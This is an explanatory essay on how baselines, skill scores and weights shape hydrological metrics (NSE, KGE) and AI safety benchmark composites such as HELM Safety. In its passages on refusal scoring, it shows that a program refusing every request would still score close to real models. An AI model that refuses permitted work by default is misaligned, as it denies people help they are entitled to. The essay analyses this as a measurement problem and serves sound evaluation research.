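Clark and colleagues also argued that shared scores help researchers compare models, which is a reason to keep a common score, whatever its baseline. The paper on the 17 baselines shows that researchers can keep a familiar score and still learn something new by adding better baselines. It is not independent support for Clark and colleagues' position, though, because all five of its authors also signed the reply to Williams.

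### How much room did the baseline leave?

Skill scores have defects too. Rearranging the skill formula shows what readers lose when, as Wheatcroft objected, they cannot see the original scores:

**model's gain = skill score × (perfect score − baseline's score)**

**model's failures = (1 − skill score) × baseline's failures**

A skill score of 0.5 means a model has half as many failures as its baseline. In a safety test of 10,000 requests, the model could have 2,000 failures to the baseline's 4,000, or 1 to the baseline's 2. The skill score alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

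The formula also shows how sensitive the skill score becomes when the baseline is close to a perfect score:

**error in the skill score = error in the model's score / (perfect score − baseline's score)**

If the baseline scores 60%, an error of one percentage point in the model's score changes the skill by 0.025. The same error changes it by 0.2 if the baseline scores 95%, and by 1 if the baseline scores 99%, which is the whole difference between matching the baseline and a perfect score. If the baseline is harder to beat, the test therefore needs more items to measure the smaller remaining gap.

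Averaging skill scores over several tests gives more weight to errors on tests where the baseline's own error is small. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) shows that an average NSE weights the squared errors on each river by the inverse of the mean flow's squared error. In the four-season example, the mean flow's squared error was 256 on the snow-fed river and 4 on the steady one, so an extra unit of squared error would lower the average 64 times as much on the steady river as on the snow-fed one. Developers who tune a model to raise its average NSE are therefore mostly rewarded for accuracy on steady rivers, whether or not those rivers matter most.

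Adding a constant to the denominator would keep the scores from becoming extreme. But where the baseline's error is very small, the constant would largely determine the score, and its size would need its own justification.

### When two baselines are close together

Scaling between a lower and an upper baseline involves dividing by the gap between them, which can distort scores at any level of performance. Seibert and colleagues warn that a small gap can make scaled scores unrealistically large. They advise checking whether both baselines are high, in which case almost any model would do well, or both are low, which suggests bad data or an unsuitable model.

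The same problem arose in an AI study. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train the same base model, which could continue a text but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They compared the results with NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA had made from the same base model. On each test, they calculated:

**progress = 100 × (new model − base model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base model)**

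The base model is the lower baseline, at 0, and NVIDIA Instruct is the upper one, at 100. Of 16 capability tests, Huang and colleagues kept the 12 on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than ten points. On the other four, they would have had to divide a new model's gain over the base model by a small or negative gap. With a gap of two points, each extra point for a new model would add 50 to its progress. With a negative gap, a higher score would reduce its progress. If the base model scored 30, NVIDIA Instruct 28 and a new model 34, the new model's progress would be −200, although it beat both.

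Each model's overall result was its median progress on the 12 remaining tests. The best model, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 76%. The median limits the influence of extreme values, and the study had at least one. On AIME 2026, a competition mathematics test, the model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7, against 21.7 for NVIDIA Instruct, the upper baseline. Its progress on that test was therefore more than 300%, whatever the base model scored. The gap was so large partly because Huang and colleagues ran NVIDIA Instruct with its reasoning mode off, while the Muse-trained model had learned to reason at length. The upper baseline was well below what a model of this size could achieve.

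Dropping the four tests made the scale more stable, but it also removed results where the new models did well against NVIDIA Instruct. All ten new models beat it on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers. Huang and colleagues list the raw scores for every test, so readers can still see these results. When the gap on a test is too small for scaling, reporting the raw scores is better than leaving the test out.

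Huang and colleagues also did not put their four safety tests on the scale. The base model did well on two of them, MASK (honesty) and FORTRESS (dangerous help), because it seldom gave coherent answers. If this model were the lower baseline, an agent's measured safety progress could fall when it made its model more coherent, even if the model had become no more willing to lie or cause harm.

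## What is lost when several errors are folded into one number?

A model of river flow can be wrong in several ways. It can predict too much water overall, make the floods too small or put them on the wrong days. The NSE is a composite score, meaning one number formed from several measurements, and it combines all these errors. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, split it into three components:

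**NSE = 2αr − α² − βₙ²**

- r is the correlation between the simulated and the observed flow. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.
- α is the standard deviation of the simulated flow divided by that of the observed flow. It is 1 when the model has the right variability, and lower when the simulated flow varies too little.
- βₙ is the bias, which is the mean simulated flow minus the mean observed flow, divided by the standard deviation of the observed flow. It is 0 when the model has the right mean.

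The formula follows from the definition of the NSE. The mean squared error is the squared difference between the two means plus the variance of the errors. The variance of the difference between two series is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so:

**mean squared error = (μₛ − μₒ)² + σₛ² + σₒ² − 2rσₛσₒ**

μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and the subscripts s and o stand for simulated and observed. Always predicting the mean observed flow gives a mean squared error of σₒ². Dividing the model's mean squared error by σₒ² and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − (βₙ² + α² + 1 − 2αr), which simplifies to the formula above.

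Very different models can therefore have the same NSE, as in this invented example:

| Model's fault | r | α | βₙ | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods come at the wrong times | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Rises and falls are too small | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Too much water every day | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The last model overestimates the flow by the same amount every day, so subtracting a constant would make it perfect. The second could be corrected by scaling up its rises and falls. The first can't be corrected so easily, but a reader who sees only the NSE cannot tell the models apart. Gupta and colleagues recommend that hydrologists report the correlation, bias and variability alongside the score.

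### A higher score for smaller floods

The formula also shows that the NSE can fall when a model improves. Rearranging it gives:

**NSE = r² − (α − r)² − βₙ²**

For a given correlation r, the NSE is highest when α equals r, even though the correct variability is α = 1. Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.8 and no bias. Its NSE is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.60, when α = 1, but rises to 0.64 when its variability is 20% too low (α = 0.8). Since no real model has a perfect correlation, tuning a model for the NSE tends to make its flows vary too little.

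Squared error favours hedging. Suppose a flood of 10 units is equally likely to come on either of two days, and the flow on the other day will be 0. A model that predicts 10 on one day and 0 on the other has a total squared error of 0 if it picks the right day and 200 if it picks the wrong one, so 100 on average. A model that predicts 5 on both days always has a total squared error of 50, so it scores better on average even though it never predicts a flood.

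Gupta and colleagues do not always treat hedging as a mistake. A forecaster may want the observed flow to match a given forecast on average, and a hedged forecast does this. Someone who wants to know whether the model would reproduce a flood needs to check instead whether the simulated flow matches a given observed flow. On the Pitten River in Austria, the simulated flow from a model tuned for the NSE rose by only 0.77 units, on average, for each extra unit of observed flow.

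### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues treated the three components as the coordinates of a point. A perfect model lies at (1, 1, 1), and the KGE is 1 minus the model's distance from that point:

**KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]**

The bias term β is now the mean simulated flow divided by the mean observed flow, so a model that predicts 10% too much water has a β of 1.1 on any river. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the KGE is 0.72 when α = 0.8 and 0.80 when α = 1, so the model with the correct variability now scores higher.

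A weighted version lets the user decide how much each error matters:

**weighted KGE = 1 − √[(w₁(r − 1))² + (w₂(α − 1))² + (w₃(β − 1))²]**

The ordinary KGE sets all three weights to 1.

To compare the two scores, Gupta and colleagues tuned the same model on five years of daily flows in each of 49 Austrian catchments, once for the NSE and once for the KGE.

| Share of catchments where | Tuned for NSE | Tuned for KGE |
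|---|---|---|
| Variability is within 10% of the observed value | 18% | 100% |
| Mean flow is within 10% of the observed value | 84% | 100% |

The correlations were almost identical. The parameters often changed little too: in 14 catchments, none of the six moved by more than 10% of its allowed range. On the Zaya River, tuning for the KGE improved all three components and still lowered the NSE:

| Zaya River | r | α | β | NSE |
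|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for NSE | 0.714 | 0.871 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
| Tuned for KGE | 0.733 | 1.026 | 1.001 | 0.452 |

In three later years that Gupta and colleagues had set aside for testing, the output of the models tuned for the NSE still varied too little, although their bias was only slightly worse than that of the others. *Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric (MFM)* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger American study that found a similar problem. In that study, by Mizukami and colleagues (2019), models of 492 catchments tuned for the NSE underestimated the yearly flood peak by more than 20% at the median.

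Correct variability has a price, however. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, proved that no way of fitting a linear model maximises both scores. Fitting for the KGE gives the same line as ordinary least squares, but stretched until the predictions vary as much as the observations. In their simulated example, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the observations, which implies these scores:

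| Line fitted to maximise | α | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.29 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| KGE | 1 | −0.43 | 0.29 |

The line with the better KGE has a 43% larger squared error than always predicting the mean. When the correlation is this weak, a user has to choose between predictions that are close to the observations and predictions that vary realistically.

### Why 0 is not a pass mark

Predicting the mean flow gives an NSE of 0, and many hydrologists have assumed that it also gives a KGE of 0. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, list studies that call negative KGE values unsatisfactory or count a model as successful only where its KGE is above 0. The list includes a study by Knoben that left negative values out of its figures.

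The KGE of the mean flow is easy to calculate. A constant prediction has a standard deviation of 0, so α = 0, and the mean is correct, so β = 1. The correlation is formally undefined because a constant doesn't vary, but Knoben and colleagues set it to 0, since the prediction has no relationship to the river's rises and falls. Then:

**KGE of the mean flow = 1 − √[(0 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² + (1 − 1)²] = 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41**

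A model with a KGE of −0.2 therefore beats the mean flow on this score, and a pass mark of 0 would reject it.

A KGE of 0 does correspond to another baseline, though an odd one. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that random numbers with the same mean and variance as the river's flow have an expected KGE of 0, because only their correlation is wrong. These random numbers score better than the mean flow on the KGE (0 against −0.41) but worse on the NSE (about −1 against 0).

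Replacing 0 with −0.41 as the pass mark would not make the two scores agree. Knoben and colleagues added a fixed amount to each day's observed flow in three American catchments, creating artificial simulations with perfect timing and variability in which only the mean is wrong.

| Standard deviation of the flow / mean flow | Amount added per day | Bias | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.45 mm | +39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
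| 2.06 | 0.50 mm | +40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 0.70 mm | +97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

In the first catchment, the simulation's KGE of 0.61 is far above the mean flow's −0.41, but its squared error is nearly twice as large. In the last catchment, the simulation has almost double the right amount of water but an NSE of 0.96. The NSE divides the bias by the standard deviation of the flow, which is five times the mean there, so βₙ is only 0.97 / 5, or 0.19, and the NSE falls by its square, 0.04. The KGE divides the same bias by the mean flow, so it is 1 − 0.97, or 0.03.

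Neither score suits every user. A flood forecaster might not mind an extra 0.7 millimetres on a large peak, but a reservoir manager could not plan with a model that predicts twice the actual water supply.

### Changing the weights moves the baseline too

For the flood forecaster, Knoben and colleagues suggest giving the variability error a weight of 5 and the other two a weight of 1, which they say raises the KGE in the last catchment from 0.03 to 0.81. In the weighted formula above, however, these weights change nothing. The variability error is 0, and 5 × 0 is still 0, while the bias keeps its weight of 1. The KGE reaches 0.81 only if the largest weight is 1 and the other two are 0.2, which keeps the same proportions:

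**1 − 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.81**

The choice between 1, 5, 1 and 0.2, 1, 0.2 seems trivial, but it turns a very poor score into a good one. Comparing the simulation with a baseline solves the problem, provided that the baseline has the same weights. Knoben and colleagues apply the usual skill formula to the KGE. With the mean flow as the baseline, the results are:

| Weights for r, α and β | Model's KGE | Mean flow's KGE | Skill |
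|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.03 | −0.41 | 0.31 |
| 1, 5, 1 | 0.03 | −4.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 0.81 | −0.02 | 0.81 |

The skill is the same in the last two rows because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the model's and the baseline's distances from perfection by the same factor. The rise from 0.31 to 0.81 comes from a decision to care less about bias. Users may disagree with that decision, but they need to know about it to interpret the score.

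As with other skill scores, readers still need the original value. If a model's only error is predicting too much water, a KGE of 0.95 means that its mean flow is 5% too high, while a skill score of 0.95 can't be interpreted so directly.

### Errors that cancel

Both α and β compare totals over the whole record, so an overestimate in one month can make up for an underestimate in another. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, demonstrated this with an artificial record of two floods. One model makes the first flood 25% too small and gets the second exactly right. Another makes the same mistake on the first flood and also makes the second 20% too large. The components that Cinkus and colleagues report give these scores:

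| Second flood | r | α | β | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 20% too large | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The second model is never closer to the observed flow than the first, but its KGE is much higher. Its extra error brings the total volume and variability almost back to their correct values, which raises the KGE more than the small drop in correlation lowers it. The NSE ranks the models correctly because squared errors cannot cancel.

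Cinkus and colleagues tried 361 sizes for each of two floods, which makes 130,321 combinations. Whenever the first flood was too small, the KGE was highest for a model that made the second too large, and whenever the first was too large, it was highest for a model that made the second too small. The NSE was always highest for the model that got the second flood exactly right.

They found the same effect in a real case, the Unica springs in Slovenia, where they compared a neural network with a model that represents the ground as connected stores of water. Over one year, the neural network had a smaller total absolute error and a higher NSE. The store model badly overestimated several floods and underestimated other flows, but its mean flow was exactly right, and its KGE was about 0.87, against 0.76 for the neural network. Multiplying the correlation error by four, with the other two weights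 left at 1, put the neural network ahead.

This case shows that the problem can occur in practice, but not how often, because Cinkus and colleagues deliberately chose a simulation with strong cancelling errors. They also relied partly on expert judgement when they concluded that the neural network was better. The network underestimated the total flow by 8% and the variability by 22%, so a manager interested only in the year's total might reasonably choose the other model.

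Refusal rates can also hide errors that cancel out. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model that refuses 70 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones has an overall refusal rate of 50%, the same as a perfect model.

Hydrologists are still looking for a better composite score. Wu and colleagues' new one combines accuracy, variability and the distribution of values, and they report that it reduces the effect of cancelling errors. It also measures distance from a perfect point, so users still need its component scores to know what kind of error a model makes.

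### When the river sets the weights

The weights in the KGE are at least visible. The NSE has a further set of weights that nobody chooses. Ruzzante and colleagues divide river flow into three parts. The seasonal part is the calendar-day mean. Departures from it that last longer than about six months, such as an unusually wet summer, form the year-to-year part, and shorter ones, such as the effects of single storms, form the irregular part. The overall NSE is then a weighted sum:

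**NSE = seasonal share × seasonal NSE + year-to-year share × year-to-year NSE + irregular share × irregular NSE**

Each share is the fraction of the observed flow's variance that comes from that part. In the invented example below, a model does equally well on each part of two rivers:

| | NSE of the part | Share, seasonal river | Share, irregular river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
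| Year-to-year | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Irregular | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| **Overall NSE** | | **0.82** | **0.43** |

The model has no skill in simulating differences between years, but on the seasonal river, simulating them perfectly would raise its NSE by only 0.05.

Ruzzante and colleagues tested 18 existing models, some covering single countries or regions and others the whole world. They called a catchment highly seasonal if the seasonal part made up more than half of the variance. All 18 models had a higher median NSE in these catchments than in the others, but 16 of them had a lower median year-to-year NSE. They also compared simulated and observed values of 41 yearly measures, such as the mean flow in each month and the lowest flow of the year. In 80% of the comparisons, the correlation was worse in the highly seasonal catchments.

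The weak results matter most for studies of climate change, which use models to predict how rivers will differ from their past behaviour. Strongly seasonal rivers are common in tropical, mountain and polar regions, which are especially vulnerable to climate change. A high NSE is little reassurance for models of these rivers, because even the calendar-day mean, which predicts the same flows every year, can get one. Ruzzante and colleagues tested it on years left out of the average and found an NSE above 0.5 at 10% of 20,338 gauges.

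The study does not establish why the models did worse. One possible cause is the score itself, since developers who tune a model for the NSE gain little by improving a part with a small share. Ruzzante and colleagues doubt that tuning across many catchments at once is a sufficient explanation, because six of the models were tuned separately for each catchment. Other causes they suggest are processes missing from the models, such as changes in glaciers, and sparse weather data in remote regions. Whatever the cause, they recommend scoring the year-to-year part separately.

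### A whole that scores higher than its parts

Separate scores can also be misleading if the baseline changes between them. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has an NSE of 0.77 in one period and 0.75 in another, but 0.80 over both together, which is higher than any ordinary average of the two could be.

A smaller invented example shows why. In each two-day period, the model is exactly right on one day and wrong by one unit on the other.

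| | Dry period | Wet period | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed flow | 9, 11 | 29, 31 | 9, 11, 29, 31 |
| Mean flow | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Squared error of the mean | 2 | 2 | 404 |
| Squared error of the model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NSE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The model's errors are the same in all three columns, but the baseline changes. Each period's own mean predicts the flows in that period well. When the two periods are combined, the baseline is a single mean of 20, which is far from every observed flow.

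The combined NSE can be higher than the NSE of every period, but never lower than the lowest one. Each period's mean has the smallest squared error of any constant prediction for that period, so replacing the separate means with a single one either weakens the baseline or leaves it unchanged.

In a dry American catchment, Klotz and colleagues found that a model's NSE was above 0.7 over the whole test period but below 0 in four individual years. In some of those years, the flow stayed close to its mean for long periods, which made the mean very hard to beat, so the model had not necessarily become worse.

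They solve this by using one fixed baseline error for every part, such as the variance of the flow in the years used for tuning. The score then behaves like an ordinary average of squared errors, so the overall value always lies between those of the parts. In the dry catchment, the yearly scores varied less with this method. The worst year by the fixed baseline scored −0.5 or lower, but the ordinary NSE had hidden this with a score above 0, because the flow varied so much that year that its own mean was a poor predictor.

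Klotz and colleagues do not consider the fixed baseline more correct than the changing one, because each suits a different question. The same is true in AI safety. Suppose a program must label requests as harmful or harmless. The test has 100 requests about weapons, 95 of them harmful, and 100 about cooking, 95 of them harmless. A program that calls every weapons request harmful and every cooking request harmless is right 95% of the time. Within each topic, the best constant policy also scores 95%, so the program's skill is 0. Over the whole test, the best constant policy scores only 50%, so the program's skill is (95 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.90. The program has high skill overall because it can tell weapons from cooking, but none within each topic because it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

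## How do weights decide which model looks safest?

Many safety scores are averages of several tests, and the result depends on how much each test counts. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five tests at Stanford University:

- **HarmBench:** harmful requests, on subjects from cybercrime to misinformation.
- **SimpleSafetyTests:** short requests that are obviously dangerous.
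- **BBQ:** multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to rely on social stereotypes.
- **AnthropicRedTeam:** messages from people who were trying to get harmful replies out of a model.
- **XSTest:** harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones.

A fixed rule checks the BBQ answers, and two language models judge the rest. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. The overall score is the plain mean, so each test has a weight of one fifth.

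The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published scores for six models as of 3 November 2025. The means below are recalculated from those scores to three decimal places.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
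| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **0.58** | **0.08** | **0.06** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0.144** |

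HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while no other test varies by more than 0.08. Ranking the models by HarmBench alone gives the same order as the mean, except that Gemini and Llama swap places. GPT-5's mean is 0.144 higher than Grok-4's. HarmBench contributes 0.116 of that difference (0.58 / 5), and the other four tests together contribute 0.028.

### Stated and effective weights

The stated weight of a test is its weight in the formula. Its effective weight is its share of the differences between the models' overall scores:

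**effective weight = stated weight × covariance of the test's scores with the overall scores / variance of the overall scores**

The covariance measures how much two sets of scores rise and fall together. The effective weights add up to 1, and a test on which every model scores the same has an effective weight of 0, whatever its stated weight. For these six models, HarmBench has an effective weight of 82% and XSTest has less than 1%. The shares of variance that act as weights in the NSE arise in a similar way.

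HarmBench also separates models in a larger group of 81. These models earned a perfect mark from both judges 67% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 92–94% on the three datasets that Stewart and Botter identified as saturated: SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest.

A test can have a large effective weight even when the other tests rank the models similarly. Without HarmBench, the six models keep the same order, except that GPT-5 and Claude tie for first place, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 0.144 to 0.035. AIR-Bench, another Stanford composite, also ranks the six in the same order, according to figures from the Future of Life Institute (2025). But it gives Grok-4 a score of 0.40 instead of 0.84, and R1 0.48 instead of 0.87. The order therefore has some independent support, but the scores depend heavily on which tests are included.

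### New models, new weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists newer HELM Safety scores, retrieved on 31 May 2026, for eight models. The stated weights were still equal, but the effective weights had changed. The 2026 columns below leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has an odd BBQ score.

| Test | Range, 2025 | Effective weight, 2025 | Range, 2026 | Effective weight, 2026 |
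|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40–0.98 | 82% | 0.47–0.99 | 33% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92–1.00 | 9% | 0.81–1.00 | 8% |
| BBQ | 0.93–0.99 | 5% | 0.14–1.00 | 48% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.96–1.00 | 4% | 0.89–0.99 | 3% |
| XSTest | 0.95–0.99 | under 1% | 0.46–0.97 | 8% |

BBQ, which had hardly mattered in 2025, now accounted for almost half of the differences. Its questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Mistral Large scored 0.14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.00, which suggests a problem with the format of their answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) saw a small model score near zero on BBQ because it often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of an option's letter. If something similar happened here, the benchmark with the largest effective weight in this safety score partly measures formatting.

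Gemini's published average of 0.87 leaves out a zero and is the mean of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from fifth place to seventh out of eight. The *AI Safety Index* includes a similar case, in a composite from the Center for AI Safety where lower scores are better. Qwen3.6 Max has no result on one of the six tests, and its average of 56.3 beats Gemini's 57.7. On the five tests both models took, Gemini is slightly ahead, with 55.6 against 56.3.

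### What would refusing everything score?

HELM's scoring rules also make it possible to calculate the average of a program that refuses every request. It would score 1 on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam. On BBQ it would score 0, because a refusal is not one of the options. XSTest has 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, so refusing them all would score 200 / 450, or 0.44:

**(1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.44) / 5 = 0.69**

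This is well below the scores of the six models of 2025 but slightly above Mistral Large's 0.67 in 2026. The program could do better by choosing "I don't know" for every BBQ question, which is right about half the time because half of the questions don't give enough information to decide. Its average would then be 0.79, close to the 0.80 of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 0.81 of GLM 5.1, even though both models are far more useful than such a program.

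### Label values as weights

Averaging a judge's labels requires converting them to numbers. Shaik and colleagues tested 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. They scored a safe response as 1, a harmful one as 0, and an ambiguous one, typically an irrelevant reply that neither helps nor refuses, as 0.5. They then recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses scored as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and with those responses excluded.

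On AIR-Bench, 24% of GPT-2 Small's responses were safe, 69% ambiguous and 7% harmful. For Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the shares were 57%, 7% and 36%. These shares give the following scores:

| An ambiguous response counts as | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Left out | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Qwen is ahead as long as an ambiguous response counts for less than about 0.53, barely above the usual value of 0.5. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and was not trained to follow instructions, so many of its replies were probably too incoherent to help anyone do harm. Whether that counts as safety depends on what the score is for, and using 0.5 implicitly assumes an answer.

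Shaik and colleagues measured how far each model's rank moved between treatments, using the 16 models that two judges both labelled. On HarmBench, where 55% of the first judge's labels were ambiguous, models moved an average of 7.44 places. On SimpleSafetyTests, where only 6% were ambiguous, they moved an average of 0.75. With the second judge's labels, the averages were 4.50 on HarmBench and 1.19 on SimpleSafetyTests. Larger models receive far fewer ambiguous labels on AIR-Bench, so their rankings there should be less sensitive to the choice of treatment.

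Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the mean score by the share of responses that are not ambiguous, which lowers GPT-2 Small's score from 0.59 to 0.18. They offer this as a diagnostic rather than a measure of safety, but it is seriously flawed because GPT-2 Small's adjusted score would rise to 0.24 if all its ambiguous responses became harmful. Reporting the share of ambiguous responses separately, which they also recommend, avoids this problem.

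The definition of "unsafe" also matters. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored responses to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, by the rules of several others. The unsafe rate was 97% under the benchmark's own rules, about 45% under StrongREJECT's and about 12% under JailbreakBench's.

### Item counts and real requests

HELM gives each test the same weight, however many items it has. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes models' results on individual items, lists 100 items in *SimpleSafetyTests* and 995 in *Anthropic Red Team*. One failure on *SimpleSafetyTests* therefore lowers the overall score about ten times as much as one on *Anthropic Red Team*.

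The number of items on each subject in a test determines that subject's weight. Stewart and Botter count 100 items in HarmBench that ask for copyrighted text and 56 about chemical or biological harm, so copyright counts for nearly twice as much. Results on the copyright items are also only loosely related to results on the other items. Stewart and Botter point out that reproducing a text depends mostly on what the model memorised in training, rather than on whether it recognises a harmful request.

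These item counts don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

**estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category**

One example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench and the frequency of each category in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered per million queries |
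|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column follows the formula, unlike the paper's own figures of 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 per million for sexual content. Claude 3 Haiku refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, yet the estimated exposure for sexual content is almost six times as high. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts in the same category, and that WildChat's users are typical.

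Models with the same failure rate can still differ greatly in how many bad replies people receive. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of "good" in 12.5% of their replies. But the researchers estimated that ChatGPT has 46,200 such conversations with teenagers a month and Claude 2,300. After weighting for severity and the quality of the replies, the potential harm was about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could use this figure to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show which model gives teenagers better replies.

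Failures also differ in severity, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. A scale from 1 to 5 puts harms in order, but it doesn't show that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2. For their mental-health test, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. On that scale, ten failures at level 1 do as much harm as one failure at level 3. If an update replaced the ten minor failures with the single severe one, the failure count would fall by 90% but the estimated harm would stay the same.

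### Three averages, three winners

The rule for combining scores can also decide the winner, even with equal weights. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The harmonic mean, which for two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b), stays close to the lower score. The strictest rule uses only the worst score. In this invented example, each rule picks a different model:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Worst score |
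|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.73 | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on the other. With the harmonic mean, a small gain on the weaker test raises the combined score (a / b)² times as much as the same gain on the stronger one, where a is the higher score and b is the lower. For model A, this is (1.00 / 0.50)², or four times as much. With the worst score, a gain on the stronger test doesn't change the combined score.

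In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) argue for using the harmonic mean to combine scores for two properties when both are necessary. They use it to rate benchmarks on how consistently each one ranks models and how well it tells them apart. They argue that a benchmark that ranks models with perfect consistency but can't tell them apart at all is useless, not half useful. The F1 measure is based on the same idea.

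Stricter rules are also more vulnerable to bad data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero on BBQ would reduce its harmonic mean and its worst score to 0, no matter how it did on the other four tests. Ranking models by their worst score is also a problem because some tests are harder than others. In the 2025 table, every model except GPT-5 scores lowest on HarmBench, so this rule would mostly reproduce the HarmBench ranking.

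### Should there be a single score at all?

Anyone choosing one model must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. If a leaderboard gives only separate scores, readers will average them in their heads, with weights that nobody else can check. A formula fixed in advance also makes it harder for a developer to emphasise whichever test its model did best on. Stewart and Botter accept that a composite score can be good enough for ranking overall safety, but they object to using it as evidence about a particular behaviour, such as refusal.

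Ranking models requires weights even when their scores are printed side by side. Scale Labs' leaderboard for FORTRESS, a test of whether models give dangerous help, shows each model's rate of false refusals in parentheses beside its risk score. The ranking uses only the risk score, so false refusals have a weight of 0.

A composite can also hide a disagreement between its parts. Deniz and colleagues compared the rankings of 24 models on an average of nine existing safety tests with their rankings on newly written harmful prompts. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.016. Seven of the nine tests measured refusal of harmful requests, and two measured whether the models' output contained harmful language. When the average included only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. Two tests out of nine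 were therefore enough to make the average useless for predicting refusal. This doesn't show that harmful language is unimportant, because the new prompts tested refusal too.

It is better to publish the composite with its components, its weights and a test of whether the ranking changes under other weights. The *AI Safety Index* falls short of this in its own grades for companies. Seven reviewers grade each company in up to six areas, weighing the evidence as they see fit. The institute publishes the averages but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can reweight the six areas but not the evidence within them.

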